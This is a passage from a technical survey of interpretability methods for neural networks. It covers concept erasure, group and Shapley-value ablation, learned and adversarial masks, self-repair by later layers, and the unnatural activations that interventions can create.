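Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe reads a property and how much deleting that property harms BERT's word predictions. For example, a probe can find the start of a phrase much better than chance, but deleting this information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. They suggest that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries. Deleting a property at one layer therefore cannot show whether the network needed it earlier.

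The evidence is weak for grammatical relations. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 directions leaves very little of the activation, and the random deletion did nearly as much damage. In a second experiment, where BERT guessed hidden words, INLP removed 820 directions for the same property. This count exceeds 768 because the directions found in a round need not be independent. Accuracy was 4.67% after both the targeted and random deletions.

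Deleting a property can also remove others that correlate with it, such as a word's position in the sentence. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues supplied the deleted labels as extra inputs and retrained the word-prediction layer. Accuracy rose to 97.3% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so deleting grammatical relations had removed much more than that property. The check is somewhat lenient because retraining with the labels raises accuracy by three to four points even when the activations are intact.

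Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties and compared INLP with two methods that delete far fewer directions. Mean projection takes the average activation of each class, subtracts the average of all other classes, and deletes the resulting direction. After it has done this for every class, the class averages coincide, so any linear score has the same average in each class. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) also makes the averages coincide, and chooses the edit that changes the activations least. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy BERT lost, with the loss from random deletion in brackets:

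| Deleted property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 85.4 (89.5) | 14.6 (0.1) | 7.3 (0.4) |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 79.5 (89.3) | 28.7 (0.3) | 23.2 (0.1) |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 21.2 (3.9) | 7.3 (0.1) | 3.9 (0.2) |

In this repetition, INLP deleted 779, 765 and 240 directions for the three properties, while mean projection and LEACE needed only 41, 45 and 12. All three methods brought a new probe close to the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. For two of the three properties, random deletion did more damage than INLP, probably because random directions rarely overlap, so deleting the same number of them removes more dimensions. With mean projection and LEACE, targeted deletion always did far more damage than random deletion.

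The two newer methods therefore give better evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations, but they suggest that it depends on them much less than the INLP results imply, with a loss of 7 to 15 points instead of 85. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend trying mean projection first because it takes little compute, and adding LEACE if the controls reveal a problem. The main weakness of mean projection is that a few extreme activations can shift a class average and cause the method to delete the wrong direction.

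### Jiang's experiment

Jiang applied INLP to small networks trained on three tasks. In Parity, the network reads a string of zeros and ones and reports after each symbol whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In S3, it tracks the order of three objects as the input swaps or rotates them, which has six possible answers. In Dyck-2, it counts how many brackets are open, up to ten. Jiang used transformers and four kinds of network that update a running state as they read: Mamba, Mamba-2, LSTM and GRU. Each network had four layers and 128 dimensions. Jiang trained four networks from different random seeds for each combination of task and architecture, for a total of 60.

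The probes read the right answer from the residual stream. After Jiang deleted a single probe direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 networks. In one transformer on Dyck-2, accuracy was 1.000 before and after the deletion. This check needs only one extra probe, and it shows that deleting a single direction, as the usual test does, had not removed the answer from the layer.

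Jiang then ran INLP at the first layer where the answer was clearly readable, with a limit of 100 directions, and deleted the collected subspace from the running network. The damage score is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - \text{chance}}.$$

This is a necessity score that uses chance performance in place of full ablation. The table gives the average over four seeds, with the score for a matched random subspace in brackets. For Dyck-2, it gives the scores after deleting 32 directions, because deleting 100 random directions out of 128 already damages performance a lot on that task.

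| Architecture | Parity | S3 | Dyck-2, 32 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.95 (0.00) | 0.97 (0.04) | 0.83 (0.04) |
| Mamba | 0.46 (0.00) | 0.97 (0.01) | 0.56 (0.03) |
| Mamba-2 | 0.97 (0.00) | 0.98 (0.02) | 0.67 (0.01) |
| LSTM | 0.97 (0.00) | 0.93 (0.00) | 0.57 (0.28) |
| GRU | 0.78 (0.02) | 0.85 (0.03) | 0.73 (0.14) |

On Parity and S3, erasure removed 0.78 to 0.98 of the accuracy above chance in nine of the ten cases, compared with at most 0.039 for random subspaces. Jiang reports that deleting a single probe direction on these tasks had caused losses of only 0 to 4.9%, and concludes that the earlier near-zero results came from the method, not the networks. However, an appendix lists larger single-direction losses on Parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, so the difference between single-direction deletion and erasure may be smaller than it seems.

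In 12 of the 15 combinations, at least one network reached the limit of 100 directions before the probes fell to chance. In the clearest case, the LSTMs on Parity, a new probe could still read the answer with 86% accuracy after 100 deletions, but the networks had lost nearly all their performance. By Jiang's standard, this loss doesn't prove that the network needs the answer at that layer, because the answer was still there. The rest of the network had learned to read certain directions and could not use others.

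Jiang also made most of the Parity and S3 deletions at the last layer, where a large loss is almost guaranteed. The deleted property was the right answer itself, and only a normalisation step and the output head come after that layer. If the head is linear, as output heads usually are, it can hardly recover an answer that no linear probe can recover. The Dyck-2 deletions are stronger evidence because they were in the first three layers, so at least one later layer could still have computed the answer from what remained.

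In one Mamba network trained on Parity, removing only 23 directions with INLP brought a new probe's accuracy down to 51.4%, where chance is 50%, but the network lost no accuracy. Jiang acknowledges that INLP removes only what linear probes can read, so the answer may have survived in a nonlinear form. For example, the normalisation step divides by the size of the activation vector and might turn such information into something the head can use. Erasing all nonlinear information is an unsolved problem. Activations edited to defeat one type of nonlinear probe have remained readable by other types.

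Jiang repeated the test on two larger pretrained models, Pythia-160M (a transformer) and Mamba-130M, after fine-tuning each on the tasks with four seeds. The limit was 256 of 768 directions:

| Task and model | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Damage score | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
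| Dyck-2, Pythia-160M | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Dyck-2, Mamba-130M | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

Only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance, so most of these erasures are partial. The results also vary widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on Parity. Even so, the Parity results for Mamba-130M show how much the result of a necessity test depends on the size of the deletion. Copying the activation at one position of the second-to-last layer from another run restored 97.5% of the logit gap. Deleting the probe's direction at the last layer removed 0.02% of the accuracy above chance, whereas deleting about 255 directions in one of these two layers removed 89%. The 0.02% figure is not a fair test of one direction, because the probe's direction held no more variance than a random one.

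The number of directions INLP has to delete is a poor measure of how widely a network spreads its information. Jiang suggests that the larger models store the answer more redundantly, since INLP had to delete more directions from them. But Parity has only two classes, so mean projection could make their averages equal by deleting one direction, whatever the model's size. Some of the 255 directions deleted from Mamba-130M may therefore reflect INLP's inefficient search.

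The layer where probes read a property most accurately is also not always the layer where deleting it has the largest effect. On Dyck-2, probes read the answer most accurately from the last layer of Mamba-130M, but deleting the probe's direction there removed only 0.7% of the accuracy above chance. Four layers earlier, the same kind of deletion removed 46%.

### INUS conditions and groups of parts

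Erasure works only for a property the researcher can label. To find which neurons, heads or other parts a function depends on, she has to delete groups of parts instead.

In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie described a type of cause that tests on single parts can miss. He called it an INUS condition, which is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. For example, a short circuit starts a house fire only together with other factors, such as flammable material nearby. The combination is sufficient for the fire, and the short circuit is a necessary part of it. But the combination isn't necessary, because a candle and a curtain could also have started a fire.

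Suppose a network can perform a function using parts A and B together, or using C and D together. Then each of the four parts is an INUS condition. Keeping only A doesn't preserve the function because A needs B. Deleting A, or even both A and B, doesn't break the function because C and D still work. Breaking it requires deleting at least one part from each pair, such as A and C. More generally, if adding parts never breaks the function, a deletion breaks it exactly when it removes at least one part from every sufficient set. Deleting an entire sufficient circuit may therefore have no effect.

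The number of possible groups grows quickly with group size. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million single cells. The parts deleted were features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many rarely active features. Deleting each of 4,065 features in one layer separately took 17.7 hours. At the same rate, deleting all 8.3 million pairs of these features would take about four years, and there are 11 billion triplets.

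Kendiukhov therefore tested only eight triplets, most of them features related to the same biological process. For each triplet, he deleted every possible combination in 200 cells and measured how much features in a later layer changed. If $d_A$ is the change after deleting A, and $d_{ABC}$ the change after deleting all three, the ratio of joint to summed effect is

$$R_{ABC} = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|}.$$

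The ratio averaged 0.59 for triplets from the same process. An earlier study of 20 pairs had found a median of 0.74. In 94% of the measurements, deleting three features together did less damage than the total from deleting each one separately. Kendiukhov concludes that the model is massively redundant, and that the redundancy increases with group size.

A ratio below 1 is not what backup copies would produce. Suppose the full damage is 1:

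| How the parts combine | Damage from one deletion | Ratio for two parts | Ratio for three parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions add up | 1/2 of two parts, 1/3 of three | 1 | 1 |
| All are required | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Any one is enough | 0 | No upper limit | No upper limit |

If each part can replace the others, the ratio is far above 1. The neurons that promote vowel words after "an" come close to this pattern. A ratio below 1 means one deletion has already done part of the damage that the next would do. This is expected in Geneformer because the three features in each triplet came from layers 0, 5 and 11, and the later ones may depend on the earlier ones. The bottom two rows also show why wording matters, since Kendiukhov uses "redundancy" for overlapping damage, whereas deleting only a part that has a backup does no damage.

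The ratio falls from pairs to triplets in any group where each further deletion adds less damage than the last, so the drop from 0.74 to 0.59 isn't evidence of a new kind of interaction. The ratio can also fall below 1 in a purely additive network. If one deletion raises a later feature by 1 and another lowers it by 0.5, the joint effect is 0.5, but the denominator is the sum of the absolute values, 1.5. To separate these cases, a researcher would have to check the signs of the effects and compare features within one layer.

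Group deletion is easy to interpret if the group is small and the researcher has a good reason for choosing it. Its main limitation is that it doesn't measure the effect of deleting any other group. A null result can mean that the group doesn't matter, that another sufficient set remains, or that the deleted parts had been cancelling each other.

### Shapley values

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the gains from cooperation among players in 1953. Applied to a network, the Shapley value starts with every part deleted, restores the parts one at a time in a random order, and records how much each adds when it returns. A part's value is its average gain over all orders. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ parts and $F(T)$ is the performance when only the parts in $T$ survive, the value of part $i$ is

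$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n - |T| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[F(T \cup \{i\}) - F(T)\bigr].$$

The keep test on part $i$ measures the first term of this sum, where $T$ is empty, and the deletion test measures the last, where $T$ contains all the other parts. The Shapley value also includes the terms in between. Dividing by the full gap makes the values of all the parts add up to 1.

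Take the three carriers from the previous section, each of which adds 2 to the decision score, with the correctness of the answer as the metric:

| Score without carriers | Gain with no other carrier present | With one other | With both others | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| −5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

With three parts, each column of gains gets a third of the total weight, so each carrier gets 1/3 in every row, even where the keep and deletion tests both give zero. Researchers can use Shapley values to find parts that single deletions miss, but not to tell whether one carrier is enough or whether two or all three are needed. For that, they have to look at the separate gains before averaging them.

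With only two parts, the formula reduces to the average of the two scores. For a subspace and its complement,

$$\phi = \frac{S(P) + N(P)}{2}.$$

A subspace with a sufficiency score of 0.9 and a necessity score of 0.2 has a Shapley value of 0.55, the same as an additive subspace that scores 0.55 on both tests. Because the Shapley value averages the two scores, it doesn't show the gap between them that reveals redundancy.

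Shapley values can also make an important function look unimportant if many parts share it. If any one of 100 copies is enough to perform the function, each gets 1/100 of the credit. A part that helps in some combinations and hurts in others may also get a value near zero, because the gains and losses can cancel.

The exact calculation requires a run for every subset of the parts, which is $2^n$ runs for $n$ parts. Twenty parts need about a million runs for each input, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small would need about $2 \times 10^{43}$. Researchers can instead sample random orders in which to restore the parts, which takes about $n$ runs per order. But sampling is noisy when parts are redundant. With 100 copies, only the first copy restored in each order receives credit, so after 1,000 orders and 100,000 runs, a typical copy would have received credit about 10 times, give or take 3.

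### Learned masks

Researchers can use an algorithm to search for informative subsets instead of testing many blindly. Each part gets a number between 0 (deleted) and 1 (kept), as in the masks that Ahmad and colleagues trained. Because intermediate values are allowed, the algorithm can use the gradient of the network's performance to adjust these numbers.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn one score $s_i$ for each part, such that the highest-scoring parts can do the task alone. At every training step, their method picks a random budget $k$ and sets the masks to

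$$m_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}},$$

where the constant $c_k$ makes the masks add up to $k$. The parts' outputs are then mixed with their outputs on another input in proportion to the masks, and the algorithm adjusts the scores to improve the network's answer. Suppose three parts have scores 2, 0 and −2. With a budget of one part, the masks are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. With a budget of two, they are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. A larger budget raises every mask, so a part never loses its place when others join it. The method is named after nested Russian dolls.

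Arora and colleagues tested their method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four language models and tasks such as arithmetic and indirect object identification. The main score is the area under the curve of sufficiency against the share of parts kept. Their method scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next-best entry. A score this far above 1 means the method often left out parts that count against the right answer. They therefore added a measure that counts only whether the right answer scores higher than the alternative and gives more weight to small sets. On this measure, their method's advantage was smaller, and an older gradient-based method sometimes did slightly better.

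Learning all budgets together takes much less computation than testing all subsets. In an extended version of the benchmark, Arora and colleagues trained each set of scores for 5,000 steps. Two rival methods that learn a separate mask for every size needed about 50 times as much computation.

A mask trained to keep a function working is evidence that the parts it keeps are sufficient. If any one of three carriers is enough, training can give one a high score and the other two low scores, since they add nothing once the first is in place. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a part is irrelevant. To test necessity, a researcher could instead train the mask to destroy the function by deleting as few parts as possible. In the same example, this mask would have to delete all three carriers.

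### Masks chosen by an adversary

A small set of parts that is sufficient when everything else is deleted may fail when some of the other parts are restored. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* therefore uses the strict standard mentioned earlier, which requires the important parts to be sufficient whichever of the others are deleted, including when all of them are. The parts are simple pieces of the network's weight matrices, and which ones are important depends on the input.

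The paper shows why testing only that one combination would be too weak. A decomposition could have a separate piece for each training example that reproduces the network's output on that example, plus one more piece that makes the total equal the original weights. Keeping only the right piece for each input would give perfect results, but the pieces would be a lookup table and would not explain how the network works. Leaving some of the other pieces in place would expose the problem, because they would interfere with the output.

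A second network predicts an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for every piece on every input, and each piece's mask can take any value from $g$ to 1. A piece with $g = 1$ must stay intact, while a piece with $g = 0$ can be kept, weakened or deleted. There are too many combinations of masks to test them all, so training samples some at random and finds others adversarially, changing them step by step in the direction that damages the output most. Training adjusts the pieces so that the output changes little under both kinds of mask, and it penalizes marking too many pieces as important.

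The researchers applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of about 10,000 active pieces, an average of 205 were important for any one token. With random masks, the model's loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.84. The adversary did far more damage, especially when it had more steps to search:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
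| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Deleting some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces can therefore destroy the output, even though random deletions rarely select those combinations. Passing a test on random subsets is weak evidence that the untested subsets are safe to delete.

This standard still doesn't establish that every important piece is necessary. If a network has two exact copies of a piece, marking only one as important meets all the conditions, because the network works whenever that copy is kept. The penalty on important pieces also favours this choice. But the network would work just as well if the marked copy were deleted and the other kept.

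The strictest version of the standard may also be too strict. Pieces that play no real role on an input can still interfere slightly with its output, and an adversary can look for combinations of pieces whose small effects add up. The paper suggests requiring robustness only to the deletions that researchers are likely to make.

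## How later layers make up for a deletion

When later components recompute after a deletion, their new outputs often offset part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. At least one later component changes its output in self-repair, whereas in the redundancy described so far, the network had more copies than it needed and the surviving ones write much the same output as before. A researcher can tell the two apart by recording the outputs of all later components with and without the deletion.

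### One deletion, step by step

A researcher might delete an attention head that raises the logit of the right answer. If the head's output pointed in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, deleting it makes the stream smaller. Normalisation divides the stream by its size, so the other components' contributions end up slightly larger. Later heads compute their attention weights from this altered stream and may copy information from different tokens. MLP neurons also receive different input, and some that had been lowering the right answer's logit may lower it less.

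The table shows how the contributions to the right answer's logit might change, with made-up numbers:

| Contribution to the logit | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted head | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Later head that suppresses the answer | −0.8 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Backup head | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.5 |
| Everything else | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Final normalisation, which enlarges the new total by 3% | | 0.27 | +0.27 |
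| Total | 10.0 | 9.27 | −0.73 |

The direct loss is 2.0 and the compensation is 1.27, so the deletion test measures only the net loss of 0.73. A researcher who saw only the net loss would underestimate the head's contribution by nearly two thirds. Half a point of the compensation comes from a head that works against the right answer both before and after the deletion, but less strongly after.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

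*Interpretability in the Wild* described an early case of this compensation in the GPT-2 small circuit for indirect object identification. After the researchers ablated the name mover heads, several other heads, which the paper calls backup name movers, began to copy the right name to the output. The circuit also has negative name movers, which push the output away from the right name.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, even though it was trained without dropout, one suspected cause. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, and replaced the output of one whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while other attention layers barely changed.

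McGrath and colleagues found a second source of compensation in the late MLP layers. In the intact model, these layers often lower the logit of the most likely answer. After the researchers ablated an attention layer that promoted the answer, the MLP layers lowered that logit less. In the middle of the network, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention supplied more of the compensation after ablations in early layers, and MLP layers supplied almost all of it after an ablation at layer 23 of 32.

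Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers and factual prompts to single heads and general text. They call the amount that a head itself adds to the right token's logit its direct effect, and define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

In the table above, this is $-0.73 - (-2.0) = 1.27$. They found self-repair for many late heads in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Deleting the same head could worsen the prediction by the head's full direct effect on one token and improve the prediction on another.

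Some of this repair needs no later head or neuron at all. If $q$ is the size of the residual stream before the deletion divided by its size afterwards, and nothing but the final normalisation reads the deleted head's output, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = (q - 1)\,\text{logit} + q\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the stream shrinks so that $q = 1.02$. The logit then falls by only $0.51 - 0.30 = 0.21$. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss because it enlarges the whole logit, of which the head supplied only a small part. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This figure is rough, since they limited each token's share to between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere they give 30% as a share of the self-repair, which would be a smaller amount.

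They also traced the weakened suppression in MLP layers to individual neurons. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, deleting the head removes both contributions and lowers the logit by only 0.3. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet on more than 40% of the tokens examined, a single neuron offset at least 10% of the deleted head's direct effect. Different neurons did this on different tokens, so a researcher cannot switch off self-repair by deleting a few neurons.

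It is unclear why training produces self-repair, since no one deletes heads while a model is in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks a component and so favours networks that can compensate. Rushing and Nanda favour a different explanation, in which each layer improves on the prediction so far and a later head does whatever task an earlier one has not done. As evidence, they observe that backup name movers also copy names in general text, so these heads have a use even when nothing has been deleted. But they note that some heads do not seem to be repaired at all, including those that continue a repeated sequence.

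### Freezing later components

To separate the direct loss from the compensation, a researcher runs the network three times. In the first run, she leaves the network intact and records every component's output. In the second, she deletes the component and lets everything after it recompute, which gives the total effect. In the third, she deletes it again but holds all the other components at their recorded outputs, which gives the direct effect. The difference between the last two runs is the effect of the later components' response.

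She can also hold only some components fixed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures how much a head $u$ repairs after the deletion of a set of heads $A$ by freezing only $u$:

$$\text{repair}(u \mid A) = M(\text{delete } A) - M(\text{delete } A,\ \text{freeze } u),$$

where $M$ is the model's performance. In the worked example, freezing the backup head at 0.3 would lower the final logit from 9.27 to 8.755 if the rescaling stayed the same, so the head's repair is 0.515. The paper tested this on four kinds of heads in twelve settings. In eleven of them, the heads whose own ablation became more damaging after the first deletion also tended to supply more repair.

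Cutting single connections shows which route the response takes. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studied heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from earlier in the text. As the researchers removed ten of these heads one at a time, the backup response grew and other heads' suppression of the answer faded almost to zero. They then left the retrieval heads in place and removed only their direct contribution to the input of selected later heads. The suppressing heads still suppressed the answer less, but the backup response did not appear. The backup response therefore seems to depend on a longer route through other components. Reduced suppression can compensate for deletions only until the suppression reaches zero.

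The direct effect leaves out everything a component does through other components, so it is not a better measure of importance in general. In the GPT-2 circuit, S-inhibition heads keep the name movers from attending to the repeated name. If a researcher freezes the name movers, deleting the S-inhibition heads has almost no effect, although the circuit depends on them. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. Freezing measures how much a component itself wrote towards the answer, while an ordinary deletion measures how much worse the network does without it.

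### When compensation makes the two tests disagree

Self-repair reduces the measured effect of deleting part of a component, but it also reduces the effect of deleting all of it. The sufficiency and necessity scores divide by that second effect, so compensation may leave them unchanged. Take a component with two parts that each add 1 to a logit. The result depends on how the later layers respond to losing one part or both:

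| Response of later layers | Net loss from deleting one part | Net loss from deleting both | Sufficiency of one part | Necessity of one part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Restore 60% of any loss | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Restore any loss, up to 1 in total | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Restore 1, but only if both parts are gone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If later layers make up for a fixed fraction of any loss, the component looks less important, but this alone cannot make the keep and deletion tests disagree. If later layers can make up for only a limited amount, the tests can disagree, and the scores are the same as for two copies when either one is enough. If later layers compensate only after a large loss, the scores are the same as for two parts that are both needed. A single deletion cannot distinguish these cases because it tests only one size of loss.

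### Graded ablation

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the size of the deletion to test whether later components switch on or respond in proportion. They had four language models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) judge factual statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the attribute it asserted. They measured performance by the logit margin of the correct verdict. In each model, the verdict depended heavily on one or two MLP neurons. Replacing these core neurons' activations with those from the partner statement removed 53–57% of the margin.

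The researchers then set the core neurons to a series of values. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on the presented statement and $a'$ on its partner, a dose $\lambda$ sets it to

$$\frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it halfway between its original value and the partner's, so the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements. A dose of −1 sets it to the partner's value, and doses below −1 push it further in the same direction.

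An ordinary ablation also gives a dose, but the researcher does not choose its size. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on true statements and 2 on false ones. Replacing it with the average, 4, gives a dose of 0 in both cases. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 on true statements and 2 on false ones, so this "deletion" strongly signals that every statement is false. Replacing it with a value copied from a random statement gives a dose of about 1 if that statement has the same truth value and about −1 if it does not. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that such differences account for much of the noise in earlier studies of self-repair.

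At each dose, they measured how much a later neuron or other direction $r$ contributed to the right verdict. To do so, they replaced its activation with its value on the partner statement, computed under the same dose, and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. Between doses of 1 and −1, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda.$$

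Here $\text{own}_r$ is what the direction contributes without the core's signal, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to that signal. A direction with negative $\gamma_r$ works against the core in the intact model, and the paper calls it a counterweight. A direction with positive $\gamma_r$ is a relay that passes the core's signal on.

In Gemma, the contribution of one counterweight neuron, summed over true and false statements, was −2.1 in the intact model and about 1.1 after a full swap of the core. If it changed linearly between these points, it would be about −0.5 at a dose of 0, where the core's signal is removed. Removing the signal would therefore weaken the neuron's opposition to the right verdict without making the neuron support it, but a deletion test would count this change as compensation. In Qwen, the corresponding neuron still opposed the right verdict after a full swap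 and supported it only at more extreme doses.

Of 81 directions that came after the core neurons, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The slopes show that these directions respond to the core, but not that the responses are linear. To check that, the researchers fitted lines to the contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested doses of ½ and −½. The lines predicted the new contributions with a median error of 9% of each direction's range, which is good evidence against a sharp switch in most of these directions, though a gentle curve could fit as well. Beyond a full swap, the responses levelled off. The proportions of counterweights and relays are weak evidence about networks in general, because the researchers had chosen directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood.

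Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the GPT-2 circuit, with two name movers as the core. Of the ten later heads in the circuit, seven had a straight-line response, and all seven were counterweights, including five backup name movers. The strongest counterweight was a negative name mover with a slope of −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the strongest backup. Two heads hardly responded. The last, another negative name mover, had a curved response, which became nearly straight when they also controlled the stronger negative name mover it depends on.

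These results support the view that much of self-repair, though not necessarily all of it, is the release of opposition that was already there. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that in some other task, a component with almost no influence in the intact network could become active after a deletion. They also found that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because the check covered swaps. A swap replaces the core's output with another of similar size, so it need not shrink the residual stream as a deletion often does.

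### Removing a direction at one layer or at many

Later layers can also restore a deleted direction by continuing to write it. In *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, Tuomi (2026) studied the average direction of the residual stream in Phi-2, a 32-layer language model. This direction is nearly the same for all ordinary text, and it keeps most MLP neurons switched off by default. Removing it at layer 10 multiplied the share of strongly active neurons in that layer by about nine.

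The damage to the model's predictions depended on where, and at how many layers, Tuomi removed the direction:

| Layers where the direction was removed | KL divergence from the intact model |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 0.52 |
| 14 | 0.27 |
| All measured layers from 6 on | 4.38 |
| All measured layers from 14 on | 0.55 |

Removing a random direction of the same size at one layer gave a divergence of only 0.020 to 0.025. The average direction is therefore important even at a single layer, but single removals understate how much the model depends on it. After a removal at layer 6, the stream's alignment with the direction was lower for many layers and returned to normal by layers 26 to 30. Tuomi attributes this recovery to the layers' average outputs, which all point partly along the direction. As these outputs add up, the stream regains the direction without any component having to respond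 to the damage.

The increase in KL divergence from 0.52 to 4.38 would not establish restoration without this measurement, because removals at several layers can together produce a larger divergence than the sum of their separate effects even if nothing compensates. The size of the increase also depends on which single-layer removal is used for comparison. The combined removal did 8.4 times as much damage as the removal at layer 10, but only about three times as much as the removal at layer 6.

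To test whether a network needs a direction, a researcher should therefore also remove it from the residual stream at every later layer. But this tests the direction throughout the network, rather than just the component that first wrote it.

### Components that others can replace

When other components can make up for the loss of one, whether that component counts as important depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who wants a smaller network can safely remove a head if the others compensate. Someone who wants to explain how the intact network reached its answer must count the head's contribution, even if other heads would have replaced it. McGrath and colleagues warn that more important components may also be more robust to ablation, in which case ranking components by the effect of deleting them would undervalue the most important ones. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about this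 problem in circuit studies, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial repair, although borderline heads may be wrongly included or excluded.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, measure directly how well one head can replace another. They remove head $i$ on a given input and record how far the output moves, $D_i$. They then multiply the output of another head $j$ in the same layer by whatever factor $\alpha$ brings the network closest to its original output. If $D_{i \to j}(\alpha)$ is the remaining change, the conditional functional substitutability of $i$ by $j$ is

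$$1 - \frac{\min_\alpha D_{i \to j}(\alpha)}{D_i}.$$

If removing a head changes the output by 0.010 and rescaling another head reduces the change to 0.004, the score is 0.6. The researcher uses the original output to choose the scaling factor, so a high score shows that a replacement is possible, but not that it would happen without the researcher's intervention after a deletion.

In an image classifier, the best choice of substitute head and scaling factor undid 37% of the damage on average. Substitutes chosen at random or by other criteria undid 20–26% when they could be rescaled in the same way, so much of the recovery comes from the rescaling. Heads with similar weights, attention patterns or outputs did not make better substitutes than dissimilar ones. The best substitute also depended on the image. It stayed the same in 83% of cases after a mild change of colour, but in only 17% of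 cases between different images, about the rate expected by chance with five candidates. A head may therefore be replaceable on one input and necessary on another, which an average over inputs would not show.

Larger models had better substitutes. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average score of the best substitute rose from 0.27 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.44 at 14 billion. Some of the increase comes from having more heads to choose from, but the score still rose from 0.16 to 0.27 when each head had only two candidates. If networks also make such replacements on their own, researchers will learn less from deleting single heads as models grow.

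Two heads may also depend on the same substitute, so that deleting either one does little damage but deleting both does a lot. Chen and colleagues therefore tested every possible set of 3, 6 or 9 of the 12 heads in an image classifier's last layer. Keeping the best six gave a KL divergence of 0.013 from the full model, compared with 0.051 for the six that scored highest on a standard estimate of individual importance.

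## False results from activations the network never produces

Later layers respond to whatever values a researcher writes into a network, including values the network would never produce by itself. Their response to such a value may be unrelated to the function under test. This response can make a part look necessary in a deletion test, or sufficient in a keep test, when the part is neither.

### How edits create new activations

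Keep and deletion tests both combine pieces of a component's output from different sources, and the network may never produce that combination even if it produces each piece. Suppose a component writes two numbers, and its outputs fill a disc of radius 1. It writes (1, 0) on one input and (0, 1) on another. Copying the first number of the first output into the second output gives (1, 1), which has length 1.41 and lies outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that copying single coordinates between enough inputs can create outputs outside the natural set for nearly every shape that set can have. The exception is a box with sides parallel to the axes, where every permitted first number can occur with every permitted second number.

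An average output can be just as unnatural. For example, a component that outputs only −1 or 1 may have an average output of 0.

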